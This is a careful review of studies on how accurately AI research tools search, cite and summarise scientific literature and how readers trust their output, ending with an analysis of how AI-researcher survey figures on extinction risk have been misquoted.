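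Al Kalbani and colleagues also ran each search only once, and the results might have differed on another day. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, compared results from four tools with a librarian's list over 16 runs. Requests in ordinary language often returned too few papers, and the results overlapped little with the list. Queries that joined terms with "and" and "or" returned more records that Kudelka could trace, but the set of papers still changed from run to run.

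Running a tool again at least widens the search. The ten deep research reports on cybersecurity that Pykälä and Kaski collected shared hardly any sources, and the tenth still added new products and techniques at about the same rate as the earlier ones. Only the lists of countries and hacking groups had begun to level off. A user who stops after two or three runs therefore can't tell how much is missing. Even when two reports named the same thing, they usually cited different pages for it. A typical pair shared only four of 678 combinations of name and source.

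### Quoting and weighing

Once the tools had the articles, they quoted them well. Al Kalbani gave all 102 as PDFs to Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to fill in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number, and a script checked every quotation against the PDF. Codex supplied 100 quotations, all word for word and on the page it gave. Claude Code supplied 101, all genuine, with three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM did worse, altering the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations and giving the wrong page for more than half of the rest.

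The tools were much less reliable at judging how an article used the term. All three recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth, but Claude Code also put 40 percent of the passing mentions in that class, NotebookLM 77 percent and Codex 79 percent. Someone relying on Codex's database would conclude that 84 articles discussed the plume in depth, when the true number was 18. A tool that made the same mistake with the literature on AI risk would classify a paper that mentions shutdown resistance once in its introduction as a paper about shutdown resistance, and might then count it as supporting the idea.

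### "Absolute consensus"

The same three tools then wrote a synthesis of the 102 articles under ten themes. The prompt required a source and page for every claim, and where the evidence was missing, the tools had to write "Not established by the provided sources." The tools also had to avoid presenting repeated but unsupported claims as established facts, and could not call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one.

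Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms who had not worked on the original review, scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Both gave every tool a higher mark for accuracy than for insight. Anderson-Frey called the writing "fine, but quite uninsightful", and her averages were 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight.

All three syntheses were more confident than the articles justified on one of the ten themes, areas of agreement. NotebookLM's synthesis contained the phrase "absolute consensus" and called the plume "the primary driver" of Europe's most severe summer storm hazards. Anderson-Frey objected to both. Schultz noted that all three tools "uncharacteristically use strong language" on this theme.

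This finding bears on sentences such as "most researchers agree", but it rests on two experts' comments about one theme in three documents. Nobody counted how many of the articles accepted each statement. The heading for areas of agreement may also have encouraged the tools to report some whether or not they existed. But the prompt had given the tools a standard phrase for missing evidence. Al Kalbani and colleagues think that the prompt made the tools cautious, and that this partly explains the lack of insight. So the overstatement appeared in documents that were otherwise rather cautious.

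The experts also found that one synthesis wrongly described the plume as a warm, moist layer. In the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several of the articles also call it moist. The tool had repeated an error already in the literature, so a reader who checked the citations could have found articles that seemed to confirm it.

The test covered one weather topic, with one run of each tool per task. The two experts gave the same score only 24 percent of the time and ranked the tools differently, and Schultz was judging summaries of his own subject. The team used the cheapest paid plan for each tool, but set the reasoning effort to the maximum. AI companies have since released newer models, which may do better. The team also left out specialised literature tools such as Asta.

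### Broader than the original

The best-known earlier evidence measured something narrower, namely whether a summary's conclusions were broader than those of the paper it summarised. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim:

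- **From particular people to a whole category.** A trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In one model's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- **From past to present tense.** Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats among the people in one study. In the summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
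- **From a finding to advice.** One abstract stated that its results had implications for government communicators. The summary recommended that they consider more formal designs.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When asked simply for a summary, ChatGPT-4o included such a conclusion in its summaries of 65 abstracts, and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so for 89. Most of the newer models drew such conclusions more often than the older ones.

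Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the full articles by three of the models with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that an AI summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for a human one. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30 percent of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 percent of the AI summaries did, which is still a large difference but only a little over twice as many.

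A prompt that told the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The share of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87 percent for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they did not test this.

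The Claude models did best, and the paper reports no significant difference between their summaries and the original abstracts. That result may understate the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries drew broad conclusions for 40 of the 100 medical abstracts, when only 20 of the abstracts did. It broadened the conclusion in 22 cases and narrowed it in 2. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the model were equally likely to do either.

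A conclusion can be broader than its source and still be true. Doctors reasonably say that a drug "works" once enough trials have shown it. Many of the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted as broad also contained words such as "may". They used the original text as the standard because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the paper claims. Most of the models failed by that standard, and the failure rates of several did not change significantly when they were retested. Running a tool twice may turn up papers that it missed the first time, but the second report will probably overgeneralise about as often as the first.

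### Do newer models exaggerate less?

No one appears to have repeated that test on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured how certain a text sounds. Five models, mostly smaller versions, rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain.

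The models changed the certainty of a scientific finding in 38 to 64 percent of cases when asked simply to paraphrase it. The rate reached 75 percent for the Claude and Gemini models when they had to rewrite the finding as news. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

The human raters who checked the method agreed only weakly with one another about how certain a sentence sounds. But the judging model matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did, so its ratings are probably usable in aggregate.

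Belem and colleagues' results cast doubt on two pieces of practical advice from Peters and Chin-Yee. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science, but a Claude 4.5 model was among the worst at rewriting findings as news. They also recommended setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is, to zero, because this had cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. Belem and colleagues found that the least random setting made distortion worse. Both results may be right, because the first concerns scope and the second certainty, but neither piece of advice is safe to rely on. Prompts also worked differently in the two studies, and those that Belem and colleagues tried reduced the distortion without eliminating it.

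The Claude model had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Deep research tools repeatedly condense their own notes, so they could keep adding certainty if those notes follow the radiology pattern, but the study did not test such tools.

AI summaries may overstate findings partly because of how models interpret general statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret present-tense statements that don't specify how many people or cases they cover. The models may interpret these statements more broadly than the scientists who write them intend. A summary that passes on the broader interpretation would overstate the finding even if the model had changed very little of the wording.

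The source text may also be overconfident before a tool summarizes it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly each section of papers in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section made the weakest claim and the abstract made a noticeably stronger one. The exceptions were the journals for the humanities and the social sciences. Thelwall used one model and one publisher, but the result matters because tools often have only the abstract when a paper is behind a paywall.

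*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 23 percent rarer in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" stayed about as common. This is consistent with researchers using AI to polish their prose, but it does not show that AI caused the change. Even a tool that copied these abstracts faithfully would convey more confidence than it would have a few years ago.

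### Papers that do not exist

A language model that answers from memory can invent a reference with a plausible title, real researchers' names and a suitable journal. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without search access for references on topics in four fields, then looked for those references in three databases. The share that could not be confirmed ranged from 11 to 57 percent across models. Newer models were not always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 57 percent, compared with 49 percent for the older Haiku 3.5.

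A reference is more likely to be real when several models give it, because different models seldom produce the same made-up title. When at least three of the models in Naser's study gave the same reference, it was real 96 percent of the time.

Searching also helps a great deal. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five searches they scored or in the three syntheses. They excluded a search by NotebookLM, which listed one article that does not exist, because it had used the answer key. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), a small test on a childhood surgical condition, found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, could be verified, while 15 percent of those from ChatGPT-4o and 33 percent of those from DeepSeek were invented.

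Invented references get into published papers, where later searches can pick them up. In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of almost 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the proportion of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of Topaz's co-authors works. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were invented. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers.

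Topaz said in Lin's interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (2026), that he started the project after nearly publishing an invented reference himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references, but a journal editor queried one that turned out not to exist. He added that review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may account for some of the gap.

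A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests the problem is much bigger. It measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in several large databases, then subtracted the share from before language models came into use, to allow for ordinary typing and matching errors. In PubMed Central, the archive Topaz also used, the excess had reached 0.27 percent of references by August 2025, or about one in 370. Topaz's count for early 2026 works out at roughly one in 7,000.

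The Topaz audit tends to undercount invented references because it left out those without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may well lack. Practical Neurology notes that the audit did not estimate how many it had missed. The method that Zhao and colleagues used tends to overcount because it treats any growth in unmatched titles as invention, whatever the cause. Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024. Neither proves that AI was responsible, though Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers that showed signs of AI-assisted writing. They also followed bioRxiv preprints through to publication and found that 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

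### Real papers that do not support the sentence

A reader can confirm that a paper exists by searching for its title, but checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it takes longer. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write research reports from the web and using another model to check each citation. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39 to 77 percent of the time. Newer versions did not always do better here either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77 percent, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54 percent.

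Longer searches made the citations less reliable. Sources supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's cited statements when it could search or open pages only twice, but 17 percent when it could do so 150 times. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80 to 58 percent. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a casual reader would not have noticed the decline.

These scores are probably too harsh. The test applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. It also counted a statement as unsupported if the judging model was unsure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions two other tests with better results. In one, the cited page supported 78 percent of claims from OpenAI's deep research tool and 94 percent from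 Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The figure evidently depends a lot on what counts as support.

All of these tests compare a statement with the page it cites, so a citation can pass even if that page repeats the claim without evidence. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage, and the reliability of the source.

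### How often do people make the same mistakes?

People hardly ever seem to invent references. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* says its authors know of no reported case, though few people were looking for invented references before AI made them common.

People misreport real papers too. Topaz told Lin in an interview that an earlier systematic review had found some kind of error in about a quarter of the references in medical papers. Authors can even miss a paper's main point. For instance, most of the articles that cited well-known critiques of the Hawthorne effect treated the effect as real. Most of the models that Onweller and colleagues tested had failure rates well above a quarter, but the two figures measure different things, and a strict judge might fail many human citations too.

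AI tools exaggerate scientific findings more than some expert writers do, but not obviously more than the media. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the media inflate around 30 percent of the scientific findings they report. Their own results suggest a similar rate for AI. If a model changes the certainty of 48 percent of findings and raises it twice as often as it lowers it, it inflates 32 percent. But the doctors who write for NEJM Journal Watch did much better than the AI models on the same articles. A policy adviser who switches from newspapers to AI summaries may therefore lose little, while one who switches from an expert digest probably gets a less careful account.

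AI tools have clearly improved in some ways. Naser describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 percent, whereas the tools that searched for Spanish plume articles in 2026 invented none in the scored runs. Search probably accounts for most of this improvement, since several recent models still invent references when they have to rely on memory. Two of the three tools that read the PDFs also quoted at least 100 articles each without changing a word. Researchers can check both references and quotations with a script, which makes it easy to measure progress and notice failures.

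There is no comparable record for judging how much weight a paper deserves or how far a field agrees. Checking those judgements required articles that Schultz's team had already classified by hand and two specialists to read the results. Without an earlier test of the same kind, nobody can tell whether the tools are getting better at making them. It is also unclear how well people make them. Schultz likened some of the tools' answers to those of undergraduates who do not address the question, but nobody gave undergraduates, or a second team of meteorologists, the same 102 articles and asked what the field agrees on.

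## Do readers trust AI summaries more than they should?

Nobody knows how well AI summaries report agreement among experts, or therefore exactly how much trust they deserve. Researchers can still detect one kind of excess trust by changing something about a text that doesn't affect whether it is right, such as its length, and randomly assigning readers to different versions. If readers trust the longer version more, the extra trust is unjustified.

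This test is somewhat unfair to readers. Outside the laboratory, answers with references may well be better on average than answers without them, and preferring them may be a sensible habit that fails here only because the experimenters added the references at random. But AI tools can add length and references to a weak answer as easily as to a strong one, so the habit is less useful than it was when an author needed weeks to read a long list of sources.

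### Length and stated confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model had answered a question correctly. Participants saw each answer with the model's explanation. Some questions were multiple-choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The models got between 50 and 63 percent of the questions right.

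People who read the models' usual explanations were too confident in the multiple-choice answers and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a typical participant rated the right answer higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time.

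In a second experiment, with 179 of the 301 people, the researchers varied the explanations. Long ones typically ran 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The barest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but did not help them spot the right ones. They rated the right answer higher 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

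Stated confidence also had a strong effect. People believed answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The researchers had told the models which phrase to use regardless of the model's internal probability, so the phrases gave no information about whether an answer was right. Readers ought to respond to such phrases when the speaker is honest, though. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to fit the model's internal probability, people's estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Readers can evidently use statements of uncertainty when they get them, but a tool that turns "some authors argue" into "most researchers agree" removes that information.

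These experiments used models that are now old and asked questions with known answers. Most participants knew little about the topics, but in that respect they resemble a policy adviser reading about alignment.

### Citations that nobody opens

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to ChatGPT, on any topic, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the group. The software added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, and for some participants it took them at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

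The paper's abstract says that the increase in trust held even for random citations, but the paper's estimates are less clear. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, and the remaining 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so all of these results look more certain than they are.

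A much larger experiment found the same pattern. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the text of Google's AI answers to nine questions and measured trust on a seven-point scale. Adding the references raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing one of them with a broken or irrelevant link made no detectable difference. Participants who had references spent about six seconds longer on each page, yet there was no sign that they noticed the bad links. (With only one bad link on a page, they were easy to miss.)

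An increase of 0.09 points is small. Trust varied more with a sentence stating what percentage of users had found the information helpful, even though the software had made up the percentage. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the figure was between 5 and 35 percent than when it was between 65 and 95 percent.

Several of the nine questions concerned contested claims. References raised trust in answers about AI replacing jobs, civilian oversight of the police and policies against inflation, but had no detectable effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may pay less attention to references when they have already made up their minds, although with nine topics some differences will appear by chance. References also raised trust less among people with a college degree and those who worked in technology, so they would probably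 affect a policy adviser less than the average participant.

People who use AI search for their own purposes also seem to like citations whether or not they are relevant. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two AI answers users preferred, and found that irrelevant citations predicted their choices almost as strongly as citations that supported the text (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The citations were not assigned at random, so answers with more of them may have been better in other ways.

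### What "statins reduce cardiovascular events" means to different readers

Linguists call an unquantified statement like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" a *generic*. It could mean that statins help every patient, most patients, or patients on average in the trials so far. AI summaries often replace past-tense findings with generics, so how people read generics matters.

For *Generics in science communication*, Uwe Peters and four colleagues took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". 432 people rated a random mixture of these from 1 to 5 on how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers also collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek.

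Readers thought the same finding about people or drugs applied more widely when it was written as a generic. Putting it in the past tense lowered their rating by 0.36 points, and hedging it lowered the rating by 0.30. Judging how widely a finding applies from the verb form is reasonable if the writer chose the form with care, but a language model may have used it by default.

Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did for how widely they applied, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Both groups also found them less credible than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople for breadth and 1.05 points higher for credibility, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 and 0.69 points higher. A chatbot's rating is not a belief, but ChatGPT-5's ratings fit with the wording it chose. Asked for the best way to report a statistically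 significant result, 64 percent of the people picked "this study suggests" and only 6 percent picked the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the generic 52 percent of the time, and wrote in one response that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices usually matched the people's.

A claim can broaden twice on its way from a scientist to a policy adviser, first when the model rewrites it as a generic and again when the adviser reads the generic more broadly than the scientist would. Each step is only a third or half of a point on a five-point scale. The study also did not establish which reading was correct, and the broad one may be correct for a drug as well tested as statins. Careful wording does not always reduce credibility, since people found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics. Hedged versions did lose some credibility, and in their written comments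 people particularly disliked "might".

### When readers know that AI wrote it

The best evidence against the idea that readers are too trusting comes from experiments with labels. Li and Aral showed one group the same text presented as an ordinary search result instead of an AI answer. That group was more willing to share it with a friend, by 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. They also trusted it 0.04 points more, but that difference was not significant under a stricter statistical check. Other studies found larger effects. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which identical texts were rated far higher when labelled "Human" than when labelled "AI". It also describes a series of 13 experiments in which people lost trust in those who admitted using AI. In some experiments, people preferred the AI-written text until they learned that AI had written it.

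Trusting a text less because it is labeled as AI-written is also a mistake by the test used here, since the words are the same. People have historically trusted fixed procedures such as impersonal calculation, and if readers saw AI text the same way, the label should raise their trust. The experiments suggest that AI summaries get more of their authority from features they share with expert human writing, such as citations, detail and a confident tone, than from the AI label.

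Akpinar and colleagues also ran an experiment with 69 people who had a background in machine learning. It used scientific abstracts, the closest thing to an AI summary in any of these studies. Each of 150 papers published before ChatGPT's release had three versions of its abstract, which were the original, one edited by a small language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Half the participants guessed which kind they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance. Of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model, participants recognised three and took 20 for purely human work. One participant thought such an abstract must be by "a well educated researcher".

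The other half knew how each abstract had been written, and 55 percent of the time they chose the AI-edited version as the best of the three. The people who had to guess showed no clear preference, so the label seems to have helped the edited abstracts. But these readers were unusual, since all of them had used language models and 16 worked at Amazon, the researchers' own company.

The paper's figures hardly support its further conclusion that telling people about AI involvement raises trust even in abstracts written entirely by AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, estimated trust in those abstracts was 0.51 among people who had to guess and 0.54 among people who knew. The paper counts the first figure as neutral because it was not significantly different from zero, but the two are practically the same. Trust rose more for the human-written abstracts (by 0.40 points) and the AI-edited ones (by 0.55).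 Nobody checked the abstracts for accuracy, so the experiment can't show which of them deserved more trust.

### What researchers say and what people do

Researchers who use AI often say that they don't trust it. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight such researchers, from fields including biology, political science and English. None would leave a literature review to a model. One called the models "a daily toolkit" but also said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." The interviewees described pasting titles into Google Scholar to check that the papers existed, and comparing summaries with the original PDFs. These are good habits, but they only establish what particular papers say, not what most researchers think.

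Eight people are too few to show how common this caution is, and a study published in September 2026 found less of it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) gave 63 people, mostly students or researchers in software engineering, about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a tool that drafts systematic literature reviews and requires users to approve its work at several stages. Asked how far they trusted the tool's summaries and reports "without additional human checking", 22 (35 percent) chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 reported low trust.

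High trust was more common among participants who did not call themselves researchers (43.5 percent) than among those who did (30 percent). This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the approvals that the tool already required. The trust may have been deserved, since the study did not measure how accurate the reports were, but participants could hardly have found that out in fifteen minutes. Nearly 70 percent of the same people said they would like more opportunities to intervene by hand, so some users evidently trust the tool and still want more control over it.

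Stated attitudes matter only if they change what people do, and distrust seems to change behaviour in the expected direction, but not by much. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations for just under 10 percent of the answers that had any, where checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address. They checked more when they trusted an answer less, but those who had looked at a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less. Li and Aral found that each extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page, out of roughly 50.

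Distrust may not help a reader who lacks the knowledge to act on it. Steyvers and colleagues also had participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and participants agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right on 33 percent of the questions and the model was right on 39 percent. Matching the model's wording to its internal probability helped people recognise doubtful answers but did not help them find better ones.

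Even experts with a reputation at stake let some errors through. *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, and found that 604 of them, about 1 percent, contained at least one invalid reference, usually to a paper that nobody could trace. One faulty reference appeared in 16 different papers, which suggests that authors copied it from each other.

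*GhostCite* found that 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 were bad at checking references. It tested them on 100 references from published papers, half of which were invalid. With web search on, the models judged an average of 38 percent correctly, while random guessing would get about 50 percent. The test was hard because authors and reviewers had already missed the invalid references, and newer models may do better.

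### Illusions of understanding

Readers can also overestimate how much they have learned. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools could leave scientists producing more work while understanding less. The tools appeal to scientists because they seem able to overcome the limits of human time, attention and impartiality. But people tend to confuse knowledge they can easily get from others with their own, so a scientist who relies on such a tool may think they understand a subject better than they do. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth. They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis worth testing but consider only those that suit the tools, and an illusion of objectivity, in which they forget that a tool reflects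 the views of its makers and its training data. If a whole field uses the same few tools, these illusions may go unnoticed.

The illusion of explanatory depth has good support outside AI. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips, and lower their ratings after trying to explain how one works. In the closest AI experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which were right. Neither that experiment nor the other studies described here measured how well people thought they understood the subject themselves.

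AI searches miss much of a literature, but these experiments did not ask readers how much of it they thought a summary covered. The label experiments suggest that the general public does not see AI as especially objective, since people usually trust a text less when they know that AI produced it. They do not test this directly, because a reader could consider AI impartial and still expect it to make mistakes. Li and Aral asked whether the text was biased, but combined the answer with four other ratings.

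*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes a related argument, also without an experiment, that fluent AI answers produce "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". It says that giving a model access to search makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing". This goes too far, because search has nearly eliminated invented references in some tests. The paper's stronger point is that a search engine returns several documents and leaves the user to decide which to believe. Someone who reads all five papers on shutdown may notice that they disagree about what counts as resisting it, but the adviser who reads one smooth paragraph about them has no reason to look for a disagreement.

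## What is different about the literature on AI alignment and risk?

Most of the tests described so far covered weather, medicine or general knowledge, where testers could establish the right answer. Applying their results to summaries of alignment research is an extrapolation. The argument for it is that alignment shares the features that cause trouble in other fields, such as copied figures and sources that aren't independent, and that some of these are more pronounced in alignment. That makes errors likely, but it doesn't show how common they are.

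### Asking 241 models about extinction

One study shows how language models answer a question that divides AI experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey question that 1,321 AI researchers answered. The models had no web access.

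The median model answered 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of researchers answered between 0 and 70 percent. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models' (23.0 points against 4.6). Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread, but the paper's reliability figures imply that single answers would still have had a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did.

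Kauk concludes that AI systems may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". That worry is fair, but agreement among the models isn't in itself a mistake. If every model had worked out a sensible average of human opinion, they would all give the same figure, though a reader still shouldn't count it as several opinions. The models also gave their own estimates rather than summarising other people's, so the study can't show what they would write if asked what experts think, and some might describe the disagreement well.

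The researchers' median was 5 percent, so the models' answers were not simply copied from the survey either. But 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and the researchers' figure has long appeared in print.

### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

That figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the previous year, and offered $50 for taking part. They got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. Each person received one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from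 extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A smaller survey in 2022 had included most of the same questions.

| Outcome in the question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
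| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The second row is odd because the people who were asked about loss of control gave higher answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Mentioning loss of control probably raised the researchers' answers by bringing a vivid scenario to mind.

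Changing the question can have far larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

In 2022 the loss-of-control version, which received 162 answers, had the highest median, and it became the famous one. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* collects some of the retellings. One website stated that "half of AI researchers" saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction.

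The 10 percent is accurate, but most of the wording around it has changed. "Half of those who answered" became "half of AI researchers", although 83 percent of the people contacted had not replied. The mention of permanent disempowerment disappeared, although some respondents may have had mainly that outcome in mind. Tegmark's version also left out loss of control, so it attached the 10 percent to the outcome in a different question, whose median answer was 5 percent. With only 162 answers, the true share of researchers who would answer 10 percent or more could easily have been anywhere from 42 to 58 percent, even among those willing to take the survey.

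The correction is misleading too. Its response rate of 4 percent comes from dividing the 162 people who answered this question by the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted. But AI Impacts showed the question to only a random subset of its 738 respondents, which made the sample smaller but did not bias it. The survey's response rate was 17 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it.

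Academic papers have made smaller errors. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) attributes the 5 percent median for "extremely bad" outcomes to 738 experts, but only 559 had answered. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 percent of 2,778 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of something as serious as extinction, but the upper figure came from a question that only a fraction of them received. The original paper is also inconsistent, with "greater than 10%" in its text and "10% or higher" in its chart. The difference matters because 10 is a round number and many people presumably chose exactly that.

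*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contains a bigger slip. It reports that when experts were asked when AI would exceed human performance, "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". AI Impacts had combined everyone's forecasts into a single curve, on which 10 percent is a probability. The paper apparently reported that probability as the share of experts who answered 2026.

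As far as anyone knows, none of these writers used an AI tool. Most copied the main number correctly, but a tool that reads their papers will repeatedly find that number with its conditions missing or garbled.

### What the 5 percent is worth

AI Impacts has a good answer to the obvious concern that worried people were more likely to complete the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and very few people dropped out when they reached the questions on extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5 percent.

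This defence shows that campaigners did not produce the result, but it also weakens the result as evidence about the risk. Some of those people had ticked a box whose example was "I can't remember thinking about this". Their 5 percent may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Field similarly found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to core AI safety concepts. AI Impacts presents the numbers only as rough estimates that disprove the idea that nobody in the field is worried, and they do disprove it.

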